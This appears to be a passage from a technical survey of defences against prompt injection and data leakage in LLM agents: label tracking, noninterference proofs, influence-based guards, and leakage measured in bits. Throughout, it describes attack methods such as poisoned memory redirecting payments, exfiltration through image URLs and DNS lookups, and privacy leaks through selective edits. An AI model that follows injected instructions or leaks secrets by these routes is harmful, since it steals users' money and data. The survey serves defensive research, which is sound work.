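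Costa and colleagues settle for explicit secrecy because noninterference would be too restrictive for a useful agent. Noninterference would in effect forbid any tool that might change public data once the agent had used a tool that might read secret data. After opening the medical letter, the assistant couldn't change the public calendar for the rest of the task. The same compromise is made in web browsers and in TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on Android phones. The FIDES proof also treats the model as deterministic and does not cover leaks through timing or message length.

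*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves noninterference for agents written in a small programming language called LLMbda. Programs can prompt a model, copy or clear a conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value and conversation carries a label. The language also tracks why code is running, so if a secret decides which branch a program takes, everything computed in that branch becomes secret too. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It covers every LLMbda program, including code that a model generates during the run, and doesn't assume that the model resists injections.

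Because models sample their outputs, the theorem compares probabilities. Consider two runs whose inputs differ only in data that an observer may not see. If both runs always finish, the observer sees each possible result with exactly the same probability. Some runs don't finish, for instance because a policy check stops them, and the observer may learn something from that. The theorem limits how much:

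Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

Here d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities that the first and second runs fail to finish. Δ is half the sum, over all results, of the absolute difference between the two runs' probabilities of producing that result. If the runs fail to finish 2% and 4% of the time, Δ is at most 3%. The full name of the property is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference.

Such a guarantee covers only what the system tracks. Garby and colleagues show this using CaMeL, a defence by Debenedetti and colleagues in which a model writes code and a label-tracking interpreter runs it. In a simplified version of their example, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false only if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. The variable still reveals whether the balance is low, and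 the program can email an attacker whenever "rich" is true. CaMeL also retries failed programs using ordinary, untracked code. An attacker can learn one bit from whether the policy blocked an attempt, and can recover a whole secret by causing enough attempts.

Agents sometimes have to act on untrusted data, so LLMbda has an *endorse* command that marks data as trusted. Endorsing data gives up the trust guarantee for that data, but Garby and colleagues prove that the secrecy guarantee still holds. In their tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, an LLMbda agent using GPT-5.2 completed 75% of the tasks, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its policies on.

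Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. When Garby and colleagues removed the endorse command, the attack failed, but some legitimate tasks failed too, and the completion rate with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%.

They also found that AgentDojo's security scores overstate how much label tracking helps. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or file that the agent's plan would never include. The agent writes the plan before it reads any untrusted data, so these attacks generally fail even without labels, and only the other 47 combinations test the labels.

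All these guarantees assume that the input labels are correct, which can be hard to ensure. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. The system must also keep the labels when it stores data. In the poisoned-memory example, if the memory system dropped the web page's untrusted label when the agent saved its summary, the agent would retrieve the false account number a week later as trusted data, and the payment would pass every check.

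### Label creep

A conversation's label can only become more restrictive as the agent reads. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in its own system, nothing else the agent reads can therefore unblock a call once the label is too restrictive for it. After a few emails and web pages, nearly everything the agent produces is untrusted. Security researchers call this *label creep*, and it explains why the checks cut the ordinary agent's score on Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20%.

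Label creep also makes labels less useful to an investigator. If the labels list possible writers, by midday they include everyone whose text the agent opened that morning. A correct payment to Alice would then have the same label as a payment to the stranger.

When APPA blocks a call, it identifies which approved steps would make the call allowable. Someone with the right authority might approve that single call, or approved software might remove the sensitive details. The agent can also read untrusted text in a disposable copy of the conversation. The copy might read a public bug report and return only a ticket number and a severity level in a predefined format. Software then discards the copy, so the original conversation never contains the report. Whoever deploys the system still has to decide whether to trust the returned values, since a malicious report could make the copy choose the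 wrong severity.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three 2026 models on 20 office workflows. It completed 87–91% of the runs, and no attack succeeded. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell to 56.5% without the disposable copies and to 35% without the suggested remedies. Two versions of FIDES completed 36–46% of the runs, and attacks succeeded in 26–35%. But Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the policies for those versions and left out several rules that the workflows test, such as which exact recipients may get a document. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how FIDES would do with policies written for these workflows.

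They left out AgentDojo, partly because current frontier models resist its standard injections even without a defence. The 152 successful attacks on GPT-4o are therefore a poor guide to how often the same attacks would work now, although newer attacks may do better.

### Regenerating the output from trusted sources

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, reduce label creep by dropping the labels of documents that the output didn't need. They use an influence estimate to choose the documents, then generate the output again:

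1. Run the model on all the documents and keep the output.
2. For each less restrictive label, remove every document that the label rules out and measure how well the model predicts the original output from the rest.
3. Choose a label whose documents predict the output nearly as well as the full set does, and run the model again on those documents alone.
4. Return only the new output, with the new label.

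They measure prediction by *perplexity*, which for a response R of n tokens and an input x is

perplexity = p(R | x)^(−1/n)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. Removing documents may raise it by no more than a set tolerance, λ. For example, a three-token response with a probability of 0.36 has a perplexity of 1.41. If removing the untrusted documents cuts the probability to 0.288, the perplexity rises to 1.51. That increase is within the tolerance of 0.2 that Siddiqui and colleagues used in their agent test, so the system would try the trusted documents alone. If the probability fell to 0.072, the perplexity would rise to 2.40 and the output would stay untrusted.

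In the invoice example, the system would remove the terms document and the stranger's email and find that the payment call was about as likely as before. It would then run the model on the user's request and the directory entry. The model would write a new call that pays Alice, and the system would return this call as trusted.

Suppose the email did redirect the payment, but the estimate wrongly attributes the call to the trusted documents. The system discards that call and generates a new one from only the user's request and the directory entry. The stranger's account number is not in the model's input for the new call, so the model cannot copy it. If the system instead kept the original call and upgraded its label, it would pay the stranger with a trusted label attached.

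A wrong estimate can therefore make the answer worse by leaving out a document it needed, but it can't put an attacker's words into an output marked trusted. A guard that uses influence scores to decide whether the original action may go ahead lacks this protection.

The guarantee covers how the system produces the new output, but the choice of documents still depends on the original output, and therefore on every document the model read. If the only labels are trusted and untrusted, an attacker can affect little more than whether a trusted output appears. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could add distracting text to keep outputs untrusted. If there are many secrecy labels, the choice among many possible subsets of documents could reveal more. If it is clear beforehand that the output must be trusted, the application can skip the search and give the model only trusted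 documents.

With two labels, the method needs one extra scoring pass and one regeneration. The amount of computation can grow quickly with more labels. If 14 documents each have their own label, there are 16,384 possible subsets, although the search usually checks only a few of them.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested this hard case with 64 questions about invented people, each with 14 separately labelled documents. The system had to find every smallest set of documents that could answer the question. It found exactly the right sets for 85.9% of questions with both the 7-billion and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They also tried *introspection*, asking the model which documents had influenced it. This gave the right answer for 1.6% of questions with the smaller model and 12.7% with the larger.

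Two other tests used only trusted and untrusted labels. One had 3,465 questions about pairs of news articles, and the system gave exactly the right label for about 74% of them. The other had 40 conversations with an agent. In the table, "upgraded" is the share of outputs eligible to be marked trusted that the system did mark trusted. "Missed label" is the share of upgrades that dropped a document the reference answer needed.

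| Test | Method | Llama 2 size | Upgraded | Missed label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Influence estimate | 7 billion | 56.7% | 22.7% |
| News articles | Influence estimate | 70 billion | 39.3% | 18.6% |
| Agent conversations | Influence estimate | 7 billion | 85% | 5.6% |
| Agent conversations | Influence estimate | 70 billion | 95% | 9.5% |
| Agent conversations | Introspection | 7 billion | 45% | 0% |
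| Agent conversations | Introspection | 70 billion | 80% | 11.1% |

The missed labels show why regeneration matters. In the news test with the smaller model, nearly a quarter of the upgrades dropped an article that the reference answer needed. In those cases, upgrading the original outputs would have labeled untrusted content as trusted. Regeneration limits the harm to a worse answer. In the agent test, Siddiqui and colleagues scored each answer's similarity to the reference answer from 0 to 1. Using only trusted documents barely changed the score when those documents were sufficient, but lowered it by about 0.3 when they weren't.

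Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these figures probably understate what current models could do. In the agent test, all the errors disappeared when the system scored the reference answer instead of the model's own, which suggests they came from poor answers, not the search. Introspection also improved with model size. The tolerance would still need tuning for a newer model, because performance depended heavily on it, and the best value was much higher for news articles than for the invented people.

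### Finding the flows that happened

An investigator can't tell from labels which untrusted text actually reached a particular action. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that looks for that text in the records of finished runs. It keeps a graph of everything the agent read, stored and later retrieved, and saves each memory with its origin, so it can connect a web comment to a payment made a week later.

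For each sensitive tool call, NeuroTaint compares the arguments with the untrusted text that could have reached them. It looks for overlapping wording, similar meaning and unique codes that it planted in the text. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call with neutral text in place of the untrusted text. This can detect text that changed which tool the agent chose without leaving any words in the arguments. But the answer is a prediction, and rerunning the agent with the neutral text would be better evidence.

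Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. They compared NeuroTaint with a baseline modelled on FIDES, using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of flows found. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and the baseline scored 0.522.

Much of this gap arises because the benchmark tests whether text actually influenced an action, which only NeuroTaint is designed to detect. In 94 of the baseline's 106 false alarms, the agent had read untrusted text and later used a sensitive tool, but the text had played no part in the call. The benchmark counts these alarms as errors, but they are correct for a system that has to stop anything an attacker could have affected, since different text might have changed the call. On InjecAgent, a benchmark that counts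 unsafe actions, both systems scored 0.99 or higher.

The baseline also missed 92 flows, which is more surprising because it is supposed to overcount. Forty were in four frameworks where it flagged nothing, so it may not have recognised their tools. It missed 25 of the 30 flows that crossed between sessions or agents, largely because its labels disappeared when a session ended. It also missed 23 of the 40 cases in which untrusted text changed the agent's decision without appearing in the arguments. FIDES as Costa and colleagues describe it should catch most of these, because the model's reply takes the label of everything in the conversation. The baseline therefore seems narrower than the system it is named after.

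NeuroTaint's own score also needs careful interpretation, because the benchmark counts the flows each scenario was designed to produce, whether or not they occurred. The share of these flows NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% to 54.7% when Cai and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent. They suggest that the stronger model often stopped the attack before it reached the tool, leaving no flow to find.

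NeuroTaint runs after the agent has acted, and with GPT-4.1 mini it missed 13 of 200 flows, so it can't replace a check that blocks payments. It can help an investigator decide which source to test in a replay. For the payment to Alice, label tracking without hidden variables would correctly list the stranger as a possible contributor, while NeuroTaint should report, also correctly, no flow from the stranger's email.

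## Measuring how much information a source supplied

Labels record which sources could have affected an action, but not how much each could have contributed. A payment gets the same untrusted label whether a stranger supplied a one-word answer or a 3,000-token document. An investigator might measure three amounts: how much text from the source was in the input, how much the output reveals about the source, and the most information the source could have passed on.

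### Text, mutual information and capacity

Counting the text is easy, but the count doesn't show how much of the text comes through in the output.

*Mutual information* measures what comes through. It builds on *entropy*, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If an output Y takes each value y with probability p(y), its entropy in bits is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a random eight-digit account number has 26.6. The mutual information between a source X and the output is

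I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about the output that remains for someone who knows the source. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) treats this remainder as noise, which in a language model comes from sampling. If account numbers are random and the agent always copies the one in the directory entry, the payment carries all 26.6 bits. A confirmation message that shows only the last two digits carries 6.6. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much someone who sees the output learns about the source.

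*Capacity* is the highest mutual information that any choice of source content could produce. Without noise, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outputs the source can cause, and noise can only reduce it. An engineer can therefore limit capacity by restricting which outputs the software accepts, without knowing how the model works.

*Quantitative information flow* is the field that applies these measures to programs. Geoffrey Smith argued in a 2009 paper on its foundations that an average number of bits can mislead about security. Suppose one agent reveals a customer's whole eight-digit account number if it is divisible by 8 and refuses otherwise, while another always shows the last two digits. The first agent leaks 3.5 bits on average and the second leaks 6.6. But the first gives an attacker a 12.5% chance of guessing the full number in one try, while the second gives a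 one in a million chance.

Smith therefore measured how many times more likely a correct first guess becomes once the output is seen, again as a base-2 logarithm. By this measure, the agent that usually refuses leaks 23.6 bits and the other still leaks 6.6 bits. A 2020 textbook by Alvim and colleagues extends the idea to attackers with other goals, such as getting close to the right value.

### Why none of these amounts equals influence

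| Source | Text supplied | Mutual information with the payee | Effect on the payee of changing the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms document in the invoice example | 3,000 tokens | 0, if its usual variations don't affect payments | None on this run |
| Yes/no field that selects one of two payees | 1 token | At most 1 bit | The other person gets the money |
| Developer's instructions, identical on every run | 500 tokens | 0 | Possibly complete |
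| One of two random bits whose exclusive-or selects the payee | 1 token | 0 | The other person gets the money |

Mutual information depends on how often a source varies, so it can be low even when the source influences each particular output. Suppose Alice is selling her business to Bob, and a yes/no field records whether the sale has gone through. The agent pays Bob if the field says yes and Alice if it says no. When both answers are equally common, the field carries 1 bit. When only 1% of sales have gone through, it carries 0.08 bits on average, although changing the field would still redirect the payment on every run.

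A source that never varies has an entropy of zero, so no output can carry information about it. If a thousand logs all contain the same developer instructions, an investigator looking for patterns in them would find no connection between the instructions and the agent's payments. Yet deleting the instructions might stop the agent from making payments at all.

Suppose the agent uses the exclusive-or of two fair random bits to choose a payee, paying Alice if the bits match and Bob if they differ. Someone who knows only one bit still has a 50% chance of guessing the payee, so that bit's mutual information with the payee is zero. Yet flipping either bit changes who gets paid. The two bits together carry 1 bit of information about the payee, so an investigator has to measure them jointly, or measure one while holding the other fixed.

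Mutual information can also be high when there is no influence. If Alice's email signature repeats the account number in the directory, the number in the signature will match every payment, even if the agent reads only the directory. An investigator would have to give the two copies different numbers to see which one the agent uses.

### Limiting what untrusted text can convey

FIDES, the agent design that tracks labels, can also limit how much information the planner gets from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues add a data type to each label and rank the types by how much information they can carry, from true or false, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text. When an isolated model reads an untrusted email, the software blocks any token that doesn't fit the required type. A policy can then allow a payment after the planner receives an untrusted true-or-false value, but not after it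 receives untrusted free text.

In the earlier calendar example, the isolated model reports whether an email contains a meeting request. If it does, the planner has the isolated model extract the date, time and participants into a hidden variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool. The email's writer therefore has one bit of influence over whether the agent creates an event, but can still choose when the meeting happens and who attends. To prevent that, a policy has to check the tool's arguments separately.

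The one-bit limit stops an email from making the planner do something outside the two options, but an injected instruction can still mislead the isolated model into giving a false answer. The planner should therefore ask only questions where either answer leads to an acceptable action. "Does this email ask for a meeting?" is probably safe. Asking whether to pay the new account given in the email is unsafe, because an attacker needs to control only that one bit to steal the money.

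Twenty-seven yes/no answers can together convey any eight-digit account number, since 2²⁷ is more than 100 million. The type labels don't record how many answers were given, because combining two true/false values produces another value labelled true/false. A safe policy would therefore also need to count the answers.

Costa and colleagues left these type limits out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested a similar design on three agents in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. An isolated model read the untrusted text and could return only numbers, true/false values and choices from fixed lists.

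| Agent | What the isolated model returned | Tasks completed, without and with limits | Attacks that succeeded, without and with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 21.8% and 22.4% | 31.7% and 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | A list of preset one-hour slots | 90.0% and 91.0% | 63.0% and 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | Bug type, file numbers and line numbers | 68.3% and 45.0% | 98.9% and 0% |

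The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes, probably because a bug report's wording often explains what the program should do. The attack success rates of zero cover only injected instructions, because Jacob and colleagues exclude attacks that give the agent false information, such as a dishonest review. Each review yields one of 121 possible pairs of scores, so it conveys at most about 6.9 bits. The agent uses the median scores, which limits the effect of any one review, but someone who writes most of a product's reviews can still control the median.

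The design also depends on how the model interprets the values. Although a single number can't contain an instruction in words, a capable model might decode a sentence encoded in a long list of numbers, so Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists.

### How much of an inserted value survives

Programs often insert values into a prompt template, such as a customer's name or a search query. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, use quantitative information flow to classify what happens to these values. They place the results on a scale with five levels:

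| Level | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact wording | The answer repeats the phrase "GDP of France" |
| 3 | Meaning, in different words | "Fix the login bug" becomes a request to resolve an authentication issue |
| 2 | Main points | A 500-word document becomes a two-sentence summary |
| 1 | A single signal | A product review becomes a score of 4 |
| 0 | Nothing visible | The output shows no trace of a system prompt |

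A second scale classifies the output as ordinary text, structured data or something a computer can execute. This matters because an attacker's command is harmless in text that nobody runs but dangerous in a tool call. Combining the two scales and reviewing 200 examples produced 25 labels, and one value can have several labels.

Xu and colleagues applied the labels to 8,119 pairs of values and outputs, which they generated by running prompts from open-source Python programs. Three language models labelled each pair and could revise their labels after seeing one another's reasons. The models' agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 7% of the values received only labels that count as blocked.

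The labels help with security analysis. In a test on 353 pairs of a value and a dangerous operation, such as running a shell command, the method had an F1 score of 81.7%, compared with 47.5% for assuming that every value gets through.

However, a value can influence the output without surviving in it. Xu and colleagues count a value as blocked if it makes the model refuse to answer, even though the value changed the whole output. A value can also leave no trace on one run and still be dangerous. Human reviewers judged whether an attacker who controlled a value could get content through to a dangerous operation, and answered yes for 4 of the 30 combinations labeled "Ignored". These judgments can differ from the label because they concern possible influence, while the label describes only one output.

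### Secrets that leak without being written out

A secret in the model's input is exposed even if it doesn't influence the output. The model's provider has received it, and an injected instruction could later make the agent send it to someone else.

An output can also reveal a secret without stating it. An agent that says it can't discuss Mark's psychiatric appointments reveals that he has some. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) counts paraphrases, confirmations, denials and selective edits as disclosures.

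In one attack, someone gives an agent a shared page that mixes genuine and invented records about a person, then asks it to clean up the page. The agent deletes the invented records but declines to delete the genuine ones, and so reveals which records are genuine. If five of ten records are genuine, there are 252 possible sets of five, so the agent's choice can reveal about 8 bits of information even if it writes nothing about the person.

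Shim and colleagues tested this and two related attacks on a defence that instructs the model to check identity and consent whenever someone requests information. The attacks leaked 43.8–75.6% of the private items, compared with 1.9–3.0% for attacks that the defence was designed to stop. An agent cleaning up a page may not recognise that anyone has requested information. Their own defence, FlowSeal, runs outside the agent's conversation and checks every write and share call, using a separate model to compare the proposed output with the protected records. It reduced leakage to 0–3.3% in all their tests.

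Secrets can also leak through a tool's arguments while the reply to the user looks normal, so a filter that reads only the agent's replies would miss them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a planted memory made the app load an invisible image whose web address contained the user's conversation. Requesting the image sent the conversation to the attacker. In an attack on Claude Code, an injected instruction made the agent put secret keys into a domain name and run the network command "ping" on it. Looking up the name sent the keys to the attacker's server.

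### Measuring leakage in bits

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, measured how much models reveal about a secret while doing harmless tasks. They gave eight commercial models a random number and told them to protect it. All eight refused direct requests for it. The researchers then asked for unrelated things, such as a list of random numbers of the same length, and trained small models to predict the secret from the replies. They used 1,000 secrets for each model and secret length, and kept a tenth of them for testing.

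Someone who has seen no replies has 6.64 bits of uncertainty about a two-digit number. Subtracting the uncertainty that remained after the best attack gives an estimate of the leak:

| Model | Uncertainty remaining (bits) | Estimated leak (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 6.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.06 | 4.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.94 | 3.70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.09 | 3.55 |
| Grok 4 | 5.21 | 1.43 |
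| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.52 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.62 | 0.02 |

Some of these estimates are probably too low. The best attack on Claude Opus 4.6 identified every two-digit test secret, which would require all 6.64 bits. However, the figures come from the most revealing of 18 prompts, and open-ended prompts revealed almost nothing.

Fairoze and colleagues suggest that models leak the number by avoiding it. Suppose a model picks two-digit numbers at random but never writes the secret one. Each number it writes reveals only 0.0145 bits, or log₂(100/99). After 500 numbers, though, the secret is still missing, along with an average of only 0.6 of the other 99 numbers. An influence score would barely reflect this, because removing the secret from the input lowers the log-probability of each number the model wrote by just 0.01.

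Telling a model more firmly to keep the secret can make it leak more. The attack on Claude Opus 4.6 identified digits no better than chance when the model had a one-line instruction, but got 64% of them right when it had a long confidentiality policy. Across the eight models, those that avoided the secret more also leaked more, but this pattern came mainly from the gap between a group that leaked a lot and a group that leaked little.

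Fairoze and colleagues also tested whether ordinary replies from Claude Opus 4.6 reveal which personal facts are in its context. At a false positive rate of 2.4%, a trained classifier detected 14.0% of the facts present, while a language model that looked for explicit mentions detected 8.2%. The experiment covered only one user profile.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, connect the leak in each reply to the number of replies an attacker needs. If a secret has K equally likely values and each reply reveals at most I bits, an attacker who wants an error rate of no more than ε needs at least

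N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

replies. For the model that avoids its two-digit secret, an error rate of 1% takes at least 385 numbers, which fits with the 500 in the example.

The paper's simpler headline formula, log₂(1/ε) / I, does not always give the minimum number of queries. If one reply reveals a yes/no secret outright, I is 1 bit and one query is enough, but for an error rate (ε) of 1% the formula gives seven.

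Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models with several attacks, including attempts to extract hidden system prompts. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the model's reasoning. The experiments measured, in bits, how much a reply reveals about whether the attack succeeded, so they don't show how much of a system prompt leaked.

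*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates the mutual information between each agent's output and a private attribute that only that agent can see, then averages over the agents. This average can hide a serious leak. If one agent in ten reveals 5 bits and the rest reveal nothing, the average is 0.5 bits. The paper also reports how often an attacker guesses the attribute correctly, which is easier to interpret.

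*SNEAK* (2026) measures leakage from a single message. A model has to write a message that hints at a secret word. An ally who knows the word should recognise the hint, but an observer who has only a list of candidates shouldn't be able to identify the word. The leakage score is the probability that the observer assigns to the secret after reading the message. With eight candidates, a rise in that probability from 1/8 to 1/2 is a leak of 2 bits. *SNEAK* separately scores how useful the message is to the ally, because a model could avoid leaking anything by writing a message unrelated to the word.

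## Using influence scores to block injected instructions

Measuring leakage takes many runs, but a security check must allow or block each of an agent's payments before it goes through. FIDES decides based on whether untrusted text was in the conversation, so it blocks many payments that users want. Several research groups have instead built guards that estimate whether the untrusted text caused the agent to make the payment.

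The guards all rely on the idea that an agent's action should depend mainly on the user's request, whereas a successful injected instruction makes the action depend mainly on the text that contains it. For example, if the stranger's email gets the agent to pay a different account, the agent might have made the same payment even if the user had only asked it to summarise the inbox. Most of the guards test for this by changing part of the input and running a model again.

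### CausalArmor: comparing the request with each tool result

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, describe a guard built on leave-one-out scores. It acts only when the agent proposes a *privileged* action, such as sending a message or writing a file. Each tool result counts as one source. The score of a source X is its leave-one-out score for the proposed call, divided by the call's length in tokens:

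score(X) = [ log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X) ] / |Y|

Here Y is the proposed call, |Y| is its length and C is the full context. The guard scores the user's request U in the same way, and flags a tool result S if

score(S) > score(U) − τ

The margin τ sets how readily the guard flags tool results. When τ is zero, the guard flags every tool result that scores higher than the request. Raising τ makes it flag lower-scoring results too, until it flags all of them.

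Suppose the agent proposes a 20-token payment call. The call's log-probability is −4 in the full context, −10 without the user's request and −18 without a certain tool result. The request scores (−4 + 10) / 20 = 0.30 and the tool result scores (−4 + 18) / 20 = 0.70, so the guard flags the tool result at a margin of zero, or at any other margin above −0.40.

Dividing by length makes no difference at a margin of zero, because it divides both scores by the same number, but it matters at other margins. With a margin of 0.1, the guard also flags tool results whose total effect is smaller than the request's by up to 2 for a 20-token call, or by up to 20 for a 200-token call.

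CausalArmor computes the scores with a small open model, Gemma-3-12B, so it can guard agents whose own models don't provide probabilities. It can process all the altered inputs in one batch, but the computation still grows with the number of tool results.

AttriBoT's tests of small scoring models didn't cover tool calls. Kim and colleagues tested such models on tool calls indirectly, by using scoring models of different sizes to guard an agent that ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Models with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all. This is good evidence that a small model can find planted instructions, which usually have strong effects, but weaker evidence that its scores match the agent's on ordinary calls.

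When the guard flags a tool result, it doesn't simply block the call:

1. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrites the flagged text to remove instructions and keep the facts relevant to the request. It sees the request and the name of the tool that the agent wanted to use.
2. Software replaces everything the agent wrote after the first flagged result with a placeholder.
3. The agent chooses its action again from the cleaned conversation.

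The second step removes the agent's later reasoning, because the agent may have already accepted the injected instruction there. In one test, a user asked an agent to follow a landlord's notice about a rent increase, and the notice contained an injected instruction to make a separate transfer. Cleaning removed the instruction, but the agent had already written that it had to make the transfer, and went on to make it. When that reasoning was also removed, the agent looked up the scheduled rent payment instead. Across all the AgentDojo tests, removing the later reasoning cut the attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%.

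CausalArmor's published procedure runs the new call without scoring it again. Siddiqui and colleagues' method also generates a new output, but only from trusted documents. CausalArmor's agent still sees the cleaned text and every tool result that the guard didn't flag, so its safety depends on good scoring and cleaning. Kim and colleagues' probability bound for the guard also assumes effective cleaning.

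The CausalArmor paper reports tests on AgentDojo with three agent models and three styles of injected message. Two of the styles were new, in case the standard one had appeared in the models' training data.

| Agent model | Tasks completed with no attack, without and with the guard | Attacks that succeeded, without the guard | Attacks that succeeded, with the guard | Running time with no attack (unguarded = 1) |
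|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6% and 56.3% | 7.1–32.5% | 0.4–0.6% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.4% and 82.5% | 2.3–19.0% | 0–0.5% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8% and 86.6% | 5.1–8.9% | 0–0.1% | 1.22 |

PromptArmor, a defence that has a model clean every tool result, stopped about as many attacks as selective cleaning, but it was slower and completed fewer tasks. It took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long as an unguarded agent, and completed 74.2% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 and 77.3% with Gemini 3 Pro.

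The two stronger models still completed 6 to 7 percentage points fewer tasks with CausalArmor than without it, a remaining loss that Kim and colleagues describe as small. With Gemini 3 Pro, the guard prevented attacks in 5 to 9% of attacked runs but caused about 6% of ordinary tasks to fail. An operator whose agent is rarely attacked would notice the failed tasks before the prevented attacks.

The difference was much larger on DoomArena, a benchmark in which another model writes the injected text and adapts it to the conversation. On 115 retail tasks with Gemini 3 Pro, CausalArmor cut the attack success rate from 88.9% to 3.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 71.0% of the tasks with CausalArmor and 73.6% without it.

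### AttriGuard: weakening commands while keeping facts

Deleting a tool result removes its facts along with its instructions. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, therefore keep the facts and weaken only the text's power to command. They define the *control effect* of the tool results on a call c as

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

where p(c) is the probability that the agent proposes the call in its real context. The reference p₀(c) is the probability if the tool results supplied the same facts but no longer steered the agent. If weakening the commands lowers a payment's probability from 0.9 to 0.8, the control effect is only 0.12, and the user's request evidently supports the payment. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the control effect is 4.5.

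In practice, no one can construct the ideal reference exactly. To remove only the words that drove a particular call, software would already have to know which words they were. He and colleagues avoid this circularity by weakening all commands in the same way, whatever call the agent proposes. Their target is the *control potency* of the tool results, which is roughly the average control effect over the calls the agent might make. AttriGuard doesn't compute either quantity, so it needs no access to probabilities. It runs the agent a second time and checks whether the same call appears:

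1. The agent proposes a call after reading the original tool results.
2. Another model rewrites any new tool results to weaken their commands.
3. The agent's model runs again on the user's request, the rewritten results and an unchanged record of the agent's past actions.
4. If the proposed call survives the comparison, software runs it. If not, the agent receives an empty result and a warning, and continues with the user's task.

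Keeping the past actions fixed prevents false alarms. If the second run started from the beginning, it might look things up in a different order, and by the fifth step the two runs would disagree for harmless reasons. But the record also includes the agent's earlier reasoning, so if the agent has restated an instruction in its own words, the restatement reaches the second run unchanged. CausalArmor's placeholder addresses this problem.

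AttriGuard has three kinds of rewriting, and each setting adds one to those before it:

- The first turns structured data into prose. A JSON record with an amount and a recipient becomes a sentence that states both.
- The second changes commands into reports. "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
- The third removes reasons and preconditions. If a document claims that the task can't continue without a payment to A, the rewritten version may mention the payment but not the supposed need for it.

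The main experiments used only the first two. Rewriting might remove details the agent needs, but the agent never acts on the rewritten text, so the rewriting can be fairly aggressive.

A proposed call is blocked unless it uses the same function as a call in the second run. If the arguments also match, apart from formatting, the call is allowed. If they differ, a judge model compares the calls in light of the user's task. For example, the judge should accept an email whose summary is worded slightly differently but reject one with a different recipient.

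In the invoice example, the rewritten directory entry still contains Alice's account number, and the rewritten email only reports that someone wants the money to go elsewhere. The second run should therefore pay Alice. An original call that pays Alice goes through, but the judge should reject one that pays the stranger, because the account differs even though the function is the same.

### AttriGuard's results and costs

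He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model. They first removed 4 of AgentDojo's 96 user tasks and 62 of its 944 combinations of task and attack. In the excluded cases, either the attack targeted the agent's text answer instead of a tool call, or the user had told the agent to do whatever an outside document said. The remaining 882 combinations therefore exclude cases like the replaced payment file that defeated LLMbda.

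Attack success fell to about zero with all four models. The table gives fuller results for two of them. Attack success is the average over four standard attacks, and He and colleagues measured the running times under one of them.

| Defence | Gemini: tasks completed with no attack | Gemini: attacks that succeeded | Gemini: seconds | Llama: tasks completed with no attack | Llama: attacks that succeeded | Llama: seconds |
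|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 16.9% | 11.5 | 59.8% | 15.5% | 14.2 |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0% | 32.4 | 54.3% | 0% | 41.2 |
| PromptArmor | 54.3% | 0.5% | 21.1 | 56.5% | 1.1% | 17.7 |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 0% | 165.5 | 37.0% | 0% | 105.4 |

Gemini's ten-point gain is odd, since a guard that only blocks calls shouldn't help when there is no attack. AttriGuard also adds an instruction for the agent to make independent calls together, which may have helped, or part of the gain may be variation between runs.

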